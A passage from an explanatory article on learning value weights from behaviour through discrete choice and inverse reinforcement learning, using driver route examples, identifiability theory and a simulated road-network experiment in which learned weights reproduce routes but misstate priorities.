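# Learning value weights from behaviour when the values are positively correlated

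## What it means to learn value weights from behaviour

Learning value weights from behaviour means using an agent's choices to estimate how much each of several values matters to it. A driver, for instance, may care about arriving soon and about saving fuel. Each road she chooses gives some evidence of how she balances the two, even if she has never put it into words. Economists have done this kind of inference since the 1970s under the name discrete choice, and computer scientists since about 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have arrived at similar mathematics and share the basic difficulty that different preferences can explain the same behaviour. This difficulty becomes acute when options that are good on one value are usually good on the other,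 as when the fast roads also save fuel.

A *value*, in this setting, is something an agent cares about and by which one can score options, such as efficiency or sustainability. A *value score* is a number for how well an option serves one value; researchers in the field often speak of the option's "alignment" with the value. A *weighting* is a set of non-negative numbers, one per value, that sum to 1. The agent multiplies each value score by its weight, adds up the products and ranks the options by the total:

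total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The weighted sum is a fairly strict assumption about the agent. It lets a large gain on a minor value make up for a small loss on a major one. It cannot represent an agent who wants less of a value, or a driver whose priorities change when she enters a crowded district.

### A choice between two routes

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The driver can take a short route through the city centre, where congestion wastes fuel, or a highway that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used,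 so a score closer to zero is better.

Suppose this driver gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability, so her weights are (2, 1). The city route then scores 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the highway scores 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4, so she takes the highway. If she considered only efficiency, she would take the city route. The highway scores higher overall because it is 0.3 worse on efficiency, which doubles to 0.6, but 0.8 better on sustainability. Dividing both weights by 3 gives (2/3, 1/3), which sum to 1, and doesn't change the ranking.

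An observer has to run this reasoning backwards. He knows the scores and sees her take the highway, but he does not know her weights. Write *w* for the weight on efficiency and 1 − *w* for the weight on sustainability. If she takes the route with the higher total, then

−2.1*w* − 1.2(1 − *w*) > −1.8*w* − 2.0(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to 0.8 > 1.1*w*, or *w* < 8/11, about 0.73.

He learns only that her weight satisfies this condition. Her true weight of 2/3 does, but so do 0.1 and 0, and a weight of 0 would mean she doesn't care about time at all. The *feasible set* is the set of weightings that explain the observed choices equally well. Here it still covers nearly three quarters of the range he started with.

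The observer learned something because the driver faced a *trade-off choice*, in which one option is better on one value and worse on another. Suppose the traffic on the highway clears, so that its efficiency score rises from −2.1 to −1.5 and everything else stays the same. The highway is now better on both values. Its lead over the city route is 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), which lies between 0.3 and 0.8 for every possible *w*, so a driver who cares only about time and a driver who cares only about fuel would both take the highway. As long as drivers always take the route with the higher total, the observer would learn nothing more about *w* from watching a thousand such trips.

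### Values that rise and fall together

Two values are *positively correlated* when their scores rise and fall together across the options an agent chooses between. On the simulated road network that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built, cars burn less fuel on faster roads, so a road segment that scores well on efficiency tends to score well on sustainability too. Most choices on such a network therefore involve no trade-off between the two values, and in their experiment some of the learned weights were clearly wrong even though they reproduced every route. In the limiting case the values are *collinear*, which means that the score differences between options on one value are exactly proportional to those on the other, and no trade-off choices remain.

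This correlation is between the scores of the options, and it depends on roads, engines and traffic. It is easy to confuse with a correlation between people's weights, such as people who care about the environment also tending to care about comfort. The two correlations can have opposite signs. With only two values, a driver who puts more weight on efficiency must put less on sustainability, because the weights sum to 1. The two weights are therefore perfectly negatively correlated across any population of drivers whose weights differ, even on a network where the two scores rise and fall together.

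*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial case. It uses a Swiss survey in which 388 train passengers each chose nine times between two connections, and sorts them into three groups with different weights on time, cost and comfort. About 262 people fell into a group that gave comfort a weight of 0.92. About 88 gave 0.70 to time and 0.26 to comfort, and the remaining 38 gave 0.89 to cost. These weights describe what the passengers care about. Whether fast trains also tend to be comfortable depends on rolling stock and timetables, and would be the same if every passenger cared only about price.

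### Weights depend on units

A weight has a meaning only together with the units of the score it multiplies, so a weight of 2/3 on time does not mean that two thirds of what she cares about is time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this warning about their own example.

If fuel is measured in a unit twice as large, such as litres instead of half-litres, the sustainability scores shrink to −1.0 for the city route and −0.6 for the highway. With weights of (2, 1), the totals are now −4.6 and −4.8, which would predict that the driver takes the city route, even though neither the roads nor the driver has changed. To match her actual choices, the observer has to double the weight on sustainability, which gives (2, 2), or one half each after rescaling. The relative weights on time and sustainability therefore depend on the unit used to measure fuel.

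The ratio of two weights is best read as an exchange rate. In the original units, one point of efficiency is worth two points of sustainability to her. Anyone who reports weights therefore has to report the scales too, and two people's weights are comparable only if they use the same scales. On their road network, the authors divide each kind of cost by that of the most costly path, which puts time, fuel and comfort on similar scales. This is a convention, and a different one would have produced different weights for the same drivers.

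The zero point of a scale, by contrast, does not matter. Adding the same amount to every route's efficiency score shifts all the totals equally, so every choice stays the same.

### What the observer sees and how the agent chooses

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from the sequences of actions an agent takes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If the agent is a driver, for example, each road segment yields a reward, and a route's value is the sum of its segments' rewards. If each segment's reward is a weighted sum of known value scores, only the weights are left to find. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) introduces the common "maximum entropy" family of algorithms. An algorithm of this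 kind starts from a guess at the weights and computes the behaviour that would follow. It then compares how often the computed and the real driver use each road, adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and repeats. The central problem, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal.

An observer can ask people to compare two options at a time instead of watching them choose. The usual model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option *a* to option *b* is exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)), where *A* and *B* are the totals of the two options. Developers of language models collect the same kind of data when they ask people which of two answers is better. Comparisons can cover options that the agent would never pick. If someone always takes road *a*, her choices show that she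 prefers it to *b* and *c* but not how she ranks *b* against *c*, which an observer can learn by asking her. But asking does not create trade-offs. If one route is better on both values, preferring it in a questionnaire reveals as little about her weights as taking it would.

A *deterministic chooser* always takes the option with the highest weighted score. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' simulated drivers choose their routes this way, and other considerations can affect the choice only when two routes tie. Each choice such an agent makes gives the observer an inequality like *w* < 8/11, and seeing the agent repeat that choice adds no new information.

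A *noisy chooser* takes better options more often, but not always. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists usually attribute the noise to things the driver responds to but the observer's data omit, so a sensible choice looks random from outside. The standard model is the logit or softmax rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its total. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Only differences between totals count, as the chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* derives, but their size now matters as well as their sign. With weights of (2, 1), the highway leads by 0.2 and a logit driver takes it 55% of the time. With (2/3, 1/3), the lead is 0.07 and she takes it 52% of the time. So a modeller who wants weights that sum to 1 needs a separate number for how sharply the agent responds to differences. A noisy driver's choice frequencies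 can also carry some information about her weights where a deterministic driver's unvarying choice carries none.

### What a value means and how much it counts

The two-route example used given scores. In practice, someone has to decide what counts as "sustainable" or "comfortable" on a road, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as a separate task. They first learn the scores from comparisons on a single value, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, regardless of how much anyone cares about sustainability. They then learn the weights from the routes that a driver takes.

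The two tasks call for different assumptions about people. In a related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean, which they think is true in medicine, but that the importance of each value varies from person to person. People can also disagree about what a value means. If one person understands fairness as balanced give and take and another as an equal division of the work, their choices may differ even if their weights are the same.

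A loosely defined score can also distort the weights. In the Swiss train study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of cases, one connection had fewer changes and the other had the shorter interval. They did not specify which was more comfortable in these cases, so the model could score either one higher. When they fitted one weighting to all 388 passengers, the model put a weight of 0.99 on comfort and practically none on time or cost, and still matched about 81% of the choices. They suspect that the model used the unspecified cases to fit the passengers' choices. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever passengers preferred, which makes its weight hard to interpret.

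Meaningful weights therefore require good scores, but good scores are not enough. In the cleared highway example, even an observer who knows every score exactly learns nothing about *w*. This difficulty is specific to positively correlated values, and defining the values better does not remove it.

### Why anyone wants the weights

Any weighting in the feasible set is enough to predict whether the driver will take the highway again tomorrow, on the same trip with the same traffic. Many useful applications need little more than this. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, at Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Recommending routes requires ranking them well, but it doesn't require knowing how much a given traveller cares about scenery.

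Explaining a choice requires more than predicting it correctly. A statement such as "she took the highway although she puts time first" is a claim about her weights, and it can be false even if the prediction was right. The train study offers some evidence that learned weights can reflect real differences between people. The algorithm was not given the purpose of each journey, yet 23% of the group that weighed time most heavily were travelling on business, compared with 9% of the whole sample.

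Weights also matter to anyone who wants to combine the values of several people. Suppose two people share a car and choose a route by averaging their weights, and the first has an efficiency weight of 0.9. If the second has a weight of 0.6, the average is 0.75 and they should drive through the city. If the second has a weight of 0.5, the average is 0.70 and they should take the highway. The second person would take the highway when alone in either case, so we cannot determine the right route for the pair from that choice.

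Learned weights can also help with situations that nobody has observed yet. Ng and Russell argued, in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that a reward function is a more transferable description of a task than a record of what the agent does. Economists rely on the same idea when they assess new policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust describe, estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to calculate the effects of tax rates that the country had never tried.

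The same step needs more care when a software agent plans trips on someone's behalf. Suppose the driver who took the highway now needs to go somewhere new, and one road is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.6 worse on sustainability than the other. The faster road suits her only if her weight on efficiency is above 0.6. Her earlier choice showed that it is below 0.73, so it could still be above or below 0.6.

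## What choices can and cannot reveal about the weights

Attempts to estimate value weights fail for three reasons. The values may be collinear, so that nothing the agent does trades one against the other. The agent may have too few options, so that her choices involve some trade-offs but are consistent with a wide range of weightings. Or the agent may be partly unpredictable, and the observer may have seen too few of her choices. More data of the same kind helps only with this last problem, where it would eventually reveal the weights. If a driver has three roads to work and always takes the best of them, an observer learns no more from ten years of commuting than from the first morning.

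A weighting is *identifiable* if behaviour determines it uniquely, given unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses. Collinear values make the weights unidentifiable, and a short list of options often does too. In a finite dataset, both problems look much like noisy data, because in all three cases many weightings fit about equally well. The remedy for noisy data is to observe more trips, and the remedy for a short list of options is to add new roads. Collinear values require roads that break the linear relationship between time and fuel, which the network may not contain.

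### Collinear values and the rank condition

Suppose that every route on a network uses fuel in fixed proportion to the time it takes, so that fuel = *k* × time. The cost of a route to a driver is then

(w_time × time) + (w_fuel × *k* × time) = (w_time + *k* × w_fuel) × time.

The driver's weights affect her choices only through the sum w_time + *k* × w_fuel. If *k* = 2, weights of (3, 1) and (1, 2) both give a penalty of 5 per minute, so drivers with either pair of weights have the same probability of taking each road on every trip. Behaviour can reveal at most this sum, and only if the driver is noisy, because a deterministic driver takes the fastest route whatever her weights.

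The rule that weights sum to 1 lets the observer recover the weights only if *k* is not 1 and he knows how sharply the driver responds to differences in cost. If *k* = 2 and he has worked out that the sum *w* + *k*(1 − *w*) is 1.4, the weight on time, *w*, must be 0.6. If he doesn't know how sharply she responds, he can infer only the product of her sharpness and this sum from her choices, and a driver who responds less sharply but cares more about fuel could make the same choices. When *k* = 1, as happens when a researcher rescales two collinear values to a common range, the sum is 1 for every weighting, so it doesn't reveal *w*.

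For any number of values, whether choices can reveal the weights depends on a matrix *D* with one row for each pair of options the agent might choose between and one column for each value. Each entry is the difference between the two options' scores on that value. Two sets of weights, *w* and *w*′, imply the same lead of one option over the other in every pair exactly when *D*(*w* − *w*′) = 0. The rank of *D* is the largest number of its rows of which none can be built by scaling and adding the others. If the rank equals the number of values, only *w*′ = *w* satisfies the equation, and unlimited data from a noisy chooser will fix the weights. If the rank is lower, the observer can move the weights in some direction without changing any prediction.

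With two values, the rank is 2 as soon as two rows are not proportional to each other. The driver who chose between the city route and the highway gave the observer a single row, with a gap of −0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability. The rank stays at 1 however often she makes that trip, so one trade-off is not enough to determine both her weights and her sharpness, even if her choices are noisy.

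If all the options score the same on a value, its column in *D* is all zeros, and any weight on it would fit the choices. For instance, if it rains equally on every road, a driver's dislike of rain doesn't affect her route. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result for rewards that the observer knows nothing about in advance. If some part of the situation changes independently of the agent and everything else in the model, the observer cannot identify the reward, however many agents they watch. The paper gives weather and customer demand as examples.

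The rank condition is either met or not, so it is a poor guide when values are nearly collinear. Rounding every fuel figure to the nearest tenth of a litre can raise the rank from 1 to 2 without adding information. Rolland and colleagues warn of the same sensitivity when an observer has to estimate how actions lead from one state to another. In practice, the closer *D* comes to losing rank, the more data an observer needs.

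### From single choices to routes

A driver usually chooses a road at each junction rather than picking a complete route from a list, and a road that looks slow may lead to a faster one. Inverse reinforcement learning covers this case. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider an agent who chooses at each step by the logit rule, comparing options by their immediate reward plus the rewards she expects afterwards. They assume that the observer knows exactly how often she takes each action in each state and how noisy her choices are, and ask which rewards could explain her behaviour.

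Their answer is that he can assign any number *v* he likes to each state and still find exactly one reward that fits:

reward(state, action) = λ log π(action | state) + *v*(state) − γ × expected *v*(next state).

Here λ is the noise level, π is the probability that she takes the action, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less she cares about later rewards. Her behaviour gives no evidence for one choice of *v* over another. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour therefore differ only by a term of the form *v*(state) − γ × expected *v*(next state), which researchers call *potential shaping*.

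On a road network, each state is a junction and each action is a road. If the driver does not discount the later parts of a trip, the shaping term for a road from junction *i* to junction *j* is *v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*). When these terms are added up over a whole route, the *v* terms for the junctions in between cancel, leaving *v*(start) − *v*(destination). This total is the same for every route between the same two points, so it cannot affect which one she takes.

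The same reasoning applies to weights. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known scores. They prove that, leaving aside events that never happen, two sets of weights lead a noisy chooser to the same behaviour exactly when the difference between the two weighted sums is a potential-shaping term. On a road network, the difference must add up to the same total on every route between the same two points. They also show that the changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same do not depend on the agent's true weights, so the observer can look for them before he has an estimate. Their earlier *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a version of the rank condition for this setting, which holds when no combination of the scores, apart from one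 that is zero everywhere, amounts to potential shaping.

Values can be collinear in this sense across routes even if they are far from proportional on individual roads. Suppose two routes lead from a valley to a village 200 metres higher, and an electric car uses 0.1 kWh per minute plus 0.8 kWh for the climb. Both routes have a steep road that takes 4 minutes, but the level road takes 6 minutes on the first route and 8 on the second. The car uses 0.3 kWh per minute on the steep roads and 0.1 on the level ones. Because the climb adds the same 0.8 kWh to each route, the routes take 10 and 12 minutes and use 1.8 and 2.0 kWh, a difference of 2 minutes and 0.2 kWh. If the car always recovers on a descent the extra energy it used to climb the same height, all other routes to the village differ in the same ratio, and an observer cannot infer the driver's separate weights on time and energy from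 her choices.

### Why known scores help so much

An observer who has to find the whole reward function faces a much larger gap than one who only has to find the weights. Cao and colleagues measure the gap by counting. On a network with 1,000 junctions and three roads out of each, an unknown reward consists of 3,000 numbers. The probabilities at each junction must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. The remaining 1,000 are the values of *v*, one per junction. An observer cannot determine them by watching the same driver on the same network for longer, but could by watching her on a sufficiently different network.

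If the observer already knows how each road scores on time, fuel and comfort, he needs to find only three weights, and he has the same 2,000 numbers to determine them. He can rule out most of the rewards that potential shaping would allow, because they are not weighted sums of these three scores. Rolland and colleagues make the general point that a reward is easier to identify when it depends on fewer features, and they give a rank condition for weighted sums with two observed agents.

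This large advantage depends on the scores being distinct. If fuel is a fixed multiple of time on every route, for example, a whole line of weightings remains possible, even though the observer has 2,000 numbers and only three unknowns. Positively correlated values come close to this case without reaching it. The theorems then guarantee that the weights are identifiable, but give little indication of how many trips it takes to find them.

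### An agent that always takes the best option

A deterministic chooser reveals less, because an observer can conclude only that each action taken was at least as good as the alternatives. This is very weak evidence about an unknown reward, since a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. According to Cao and colleagues, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching someone minimise it, which is close to the problem of finding weights.

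When the scores are known, each choice gives one linear inequality on the weights, such as *w* < 8/11 from the highway trip. The weightings that satisfy all the inequalities form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides. With two values, the polytope is an interval of weights on the first value, and with three it is a polygon inside a triangle. Each corner of the triangle puts all the weight on one value.

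Take three routes, with the cost in time first and the cost in fuel second:

| Route | Time | Fuel | Total cost when time has weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 9 + 3*w* |
| C | 9 | 13 | 13 − 4*w* |

A driver who takes A could have any time weight *w* from 1/3 to 3/4, because A is best whenever 10 ≤ 9 + 3*w* and 10 ≤ 13 − 4*w*. A driver who gives fuel nearly twice the weight of time and one who gives time nearly three times the weight of fuel would therefore both take A every day. Taking C narrows the range more, to time weights between 3/4 and 1.

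Each limit comes from an exchange the driver turned down. Moving from A to B would save 1 unit of fuel but add 2 units of time, so the limit is 1/(1 + 2). Moving to C would save 1 unit of time but add 3 units of fuel, so the limit is 3/(3 + 1). In general, the limit is the difference in fuel divided by the sum of the two differences, ignoring signs. A fourth route at (11, 11) would not narrow the interval, since A is better at every *w*. A fourth route at (11, 8.5) would split the interval at 0.6. If she still took A, her weight would lie between 0.6 and 0.75, and if she switched to the new route, it would lie between 1/3 and 0.6. A choice can narrow the interval only if it offers a trade-off whose limit falls inside it.

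Positive correlation makes trade-offs rarer. Suppose the differences in time and fuel between two random routes follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. The choice involves a trade-off when the two differences have opposite signs. After rescaling, each pair of routes corresponds to a random direction on a circle, and the trade-offs fall in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). The share of choices that involve a trade-off is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, which is 50% when ρ = 0, 14% when ρ = 0.9 and 4.5% when ρ = 0.99. Here ρ measures the correlation between the differences within each choice. Long trips take more time and more fuel than short ones, but that doesn't show how time and fuel are related among the routes available for a given trip.

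The distribution on a real network may be quite different. For instance, if the motorway is usually better on both values, the differences do not average to zero and trade-offs are even rarer than the formula predicts.

When new trade-offs keep arriving, an observer can learn a deterministic driver's weights fairly quickly. Suppose she faces *N* new pairs of routes, time and fuel differences have the same spread, and her true weight is one half. The feasible interval then has an average width of about (π/*N*) × √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). Narrowing it to 0.1 takes about 30 choices when ρ = 0, 140 when ρ = 0.9 and 440 when ρ = 0.99. High correlation therefore slows learning about such a driver, but a fixed list of routes is worse because it stops the interval from shrinking.

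### An agent that only tends to take the better option

For a noisy chooser, the observer can work out in advance how precisely a set of choices will determine the weights. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes, and the first is better by *x*₁ on time and by *x*₂ on fuel. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of her odds of taking it is

β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂,

where each coefficient β is a weight multiplied by her sharpness. Let *p* be the probability that she takes the first route. The curvature of the log-likelihood measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the observer moves away from the best estimate. For one choice, this *information matrix* has *p*(1 − *p*)*x*₁² and *p*(1 − *p*)*x*₂² on its diagonal and *p*(1 − *p*)*x*₁*x*₂ in the other two places. Adding up the matrices for all choices and inverting the result gives the approximate variances and covariance of the estimated coefficients.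 With more than two routes, the matrix for one choice is the covariance of the routes' scores, with each route counted according to the probability that she takes it.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 1/4, when she is equally likely to take either route, and it approaches zero as her choice becomes certain.

Suppose now that her preferences are weak, so that *p* stays close to one half, and that both differences have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ. It helps to rewrite the log-odds as

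(β₁ + β₂) × (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + (β₁ − β₂) × (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2.

The sum of the coefficients multiplies a quantity with variance (1 + ρ)/2, and their difference multiplies a quantity with variance (1 − ρ)/2. These two quantities are uncorrelated, so the observer in effect estimates the sum and the difference separately. After *N* choices, the variance of the estimated sum is 8/(*N*(1 + ρ)) and the variance of the estimated difference is 8/(*N*(1 − ρ)). The variance for the difference is larger by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 19 when ρ = 0.9 and 199 when ρ = 0.99.

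The variance of a single coefficient is 4/(*N*(1 − ρ²)), which gives the number of choices needed for a given precision:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the sum after 400 choices | Standard error of the difference after 400 choices | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 on one coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | about 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.41 | about 20,000 |

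High correlation makes the sum of the coefficients slightly easier to estimate. Since the weights sum to 1, this sum is the driver's sharpness. The observer wants to know how she divides her concern between time and fuel, and all the information about that is in the difference between the coefficients. For a driver with a sharpness of 1, the true difference lies between −1 and 1. With a standard error of 1.41, the observer has therefore learned practically nothing about her weights from 400 choices, although he now knows quite well how strongly she responds when one route is better on both time and fuel.

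Errors in the two coefficients also tend to offset each other. If the estimate for time is too high, the estimate for fuel is usually too low by a similar amount, and the predicted choices hardly change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues saw this on their simulated network, where errors in other weights usually offset a wrong weight on sustainability.

The same arithmetic applies when people compare two answers from a language model. If the more helpful answer is nearly always the more accurate one, a few hundred comparisons will establish that people prefer good answers but provide little evidence of whether they would give up accuracy for helpfulness.

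This also affects what guarantees about learning speed mean. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of a common maximum-entropy method falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observed trips. When actions have predictable results, as they do on a road network, and the agent follows the assumed model, no method can do better except by logarithmic factors. But they measure error in a norm that counts mistakes in the weights by how much they change behaviour. The matrix behind this norm is the information matrix multiplied by the noise level. In the example with ρ = 0.99, a mistake of 0.5 on both coefficients counts 199 times less when the two mistakes are in opposite directions than when they are in the same direction. The error can therefore be small in this norm while the split between time and fuel is still far off. Their theorem requires some curvature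 in every direction, which is the rank condition again, and the number of trips needed before it applies grows as the smallest curvature shrinks.

### Noise and scale

Even when the rank is full, the logit rule leaves one ambiguity. If a driver's weights and noise level all double, every choice probability stays the same. An observer who sees her take the better route 90% of the time cannot tell whether she cares a great deal but is easily distracted, or cares only a little but pays close attention. Researchers therefore fix one of the two quantities. Economists usually fix the noise level and let the weights take any size, while requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes their total and leaves the noise level to be estimated. Both conventions give the same ratios between the weights, which the choices do reveal.

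The choices also don't reveal where the noise comes from. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, compares two explanations. In the first, common in economics, the agent responds to things missing from the observer's data. If these add a random shock to each option's total, and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the logit rule follows. In the second, common in machine learning, the agent deliberately picks the probabilities that maximise the total plus a bonus for variety, measured by entropy. This leads to the same rule. Kang proves that the two models predict the same behaviour when their scales match, so no record of states and actions can show which is correct.

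The noise can nevertheless be useful. Consider routes A, B and C again, and suppose that a driver with a time weight of 0.5 and a sharpness of 2 follows the logit rule. The routes cost her 10, 10.5 and 11, and she takes them on 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of days. The logarithm of the ratio between A and B is 1, and between A and C it is 2. An observer who writes *s* for her sharpness can set up two equations:

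*s*(3*w* − 1) = 1 and *s*(3 − 4*w*) = 2.

Their only solution is *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 2. A deterministic driver's choice among the same three routes could only place her weight between 1/3 and 3/4. This driver's weight can be determined exactly because she occasionally chooses B and C, and how often she chooses each shows how close it comes to A.

Too little noise makes this impractical. With a sharpness of 20, she would take A about 22,000 times as often as B, and the observer would learn little more than the interval. With too much noise, she takes all three routes about equally often, and her choices hardly depend on her weights. If the observer knows the noise level, a repeated choice between two fixed routes is most informative when she takes the better one about 92% of the time.

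The noise also has to depend on how much better one road is than another by the driver's own weights. If she takes A except on one day in twenty, when she picks a road by rolling a die, her deviations carry no information about her weights, and the observer learns no more than he would if she always took A.

All of this requires the observer to have the right model of the noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of human choice will never be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow settings, and that small errors in the model might cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Suppose the driver in the example forgets about B on half of all days. She then takes B on only 12.2% of days, and an observer who assumes she always considers all three routes will estimate her time weight at 0.56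 instead of 0.50. More observations will shrink the standard error towards zero without correcting the estimate.

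## A road-network experiment in which wrong weights reproduced every route

Nobody knows a real driver's true weights, so testing whether an algorithm can recover them requires simulated drivers. In the study that the two-route example comes from, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose weights for simulated drivers on a road network called Roadworld, then used an algorithm to infer those weights from the drivers' routes.

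The algorithm had better data than a real observer could expect. The drivers actually chose by a weighted sum of value scores, the scores were almost exact, and the algorithm had a complete record of what each driver would do from every starting point. Poor scores and too few trips therefore can't explain why some of the inferred weights were wrong.

### The network and its drivers

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, fitted several models to GPS records of taxis on part of the Shanghai road network. They could test how well each model predicted routes, even to destinations missing from the training data, but not whether the inferred preferences were correct, because they had no independent record of what the drivers cared about.

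Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues took an extract of this network with 714 one-way road segments and replaced the taxis with simulated cars. Every car heads for a fixed destination, and at the end of each segment its driver chooses the next one. There are three values: sustainability, which depends on fuel, comfort, and efficiency, which depends on time. The cost of a segment is its length multiplied by a fixed cost for its type of road:

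| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

A segment's value score is its cost with a minus sign, after the rescaling that puts the three kinds of cost on similar scales.

The experiment used ten simulated drivers, each with weights that are multiples of one third. Three drivers care about a single value, six divide their weight between two values, and one weighs all three equally. The weightings below list sustainability first, then comfort, then efficiency. For example, a driver with (0, 0.33, 0.67) ignores sustainability (fuel) and gives efficiency (time) twice the weight of comfort. All ten drivers choose deterministically.

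The algorithm started from value scores produced by a small model, which had been trained on 7,000 comparisons between routes. These scores were almost identical to the true ones, and using the true scores instead did not make the search for the weights any more precise.

### How the algorithm searches for the weights

The algorithm belongs to the maximum-entropy family and works as follows:

1. Start with any weight between 0 and 1 for each value.
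2. Count how often the real driver takes each road out of each segment.
3. Give every road a total score, using the current weights.
4. Work backwards from the destination to find how likely a driver with these weights would be to take each road. Better roads get higher probabilities.
5. Calculate how often this computed driver would take each road out of each segment.
6. Adjust the weights according to the difference between the two sets of counts, and return to step 3.

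With real data, an observer would do step 2 by adding up recorded trips. The authors knew each driver's rule, so they calculated the counts exactly.

In step 6, the weight on a value changes by

−λ × Σ (computed count − real count) × value score,

where the sum covers all roads and λ sets the size of the step. A count multiplied by a score, added up over all roads, gives the total score of all the trips. The sum is therefore the computed driver's total on that value minus the real driver's. If the computed routes use more fuel than the real ones, the weight on sustainability goes up. If they use less, it goes down.

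### Perfect routes, wrong weights

The difference between the two sets of counts fell to exactly zero for all ten drivers in all ten runs. The computed driver takes the same route as the real one from every starting segment, except where two routes tie.

The learned weights were often close to the true ones, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues single out four drivers for whom they were not:

| True weights | Learned weights | Average scores with true weights | Average scores with learned weights | Accuracy on random pairs of routes |
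|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | (−6.798, −8.991, −4.819) | (−6.795, −8.858, −4.817) | 0.950 |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | (−6.978, −8.340, −5.047) | (−6.970, −8.215, −5.041) | 0.983 |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | (−6.766, −9.061, −4.813) | (−6.754, −8.968, −4.798) | 0.978 |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | (−6.556, −10.08, −4.726) | (−6.553, −9.945, −4.722) | 0.981 |

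The average scores come from 1,000 sampled trips. They differ slightly between the true and learned weights because the starting points were random and some routes tie.

The driver in the top row doesn't care about fuel at all, but the learned weights give it about 15% of the total. She weights time twice as heavily as comfort, but the learned weights for the two are almost equal. An observer who relied on the learned weights would correctly predict all her trips to this destination but would be wrong about her priorities.

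The last column comes from a separate test of whether the true and learned weights ranked pairs of routes the same way. The test used 1,000 random pairs, including poor routes that no driver would take. For the driver in the top row, the weights disagreed on about 50 pairs. Some of these may be near-ties, since any difference below 0.04 counted as a tie. In the rest, the two sets of weights favour different routes, so her choice between any one of these pairs would have ruled out the learned weights. She never faced such a choice on her trips to the destination.

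The errors follow a pattern, which simple arithmetic on the published weights brings out:

| True weights | True weight on sustainability plus efficiency | Learned weight on sustainability plus efficiency | Error in this sum | Largest error in a single weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | 0.67 | 0.595 | −0.075 | −0.223 (efficiency) |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.305 | −0.025 | −0.152 (efficiency) |
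| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0.67 | 0.682 | +0.012 | +0.141 (efficiency) |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | 1.00 | 0.983 | −0.017 | −0.096 (efficiency) |

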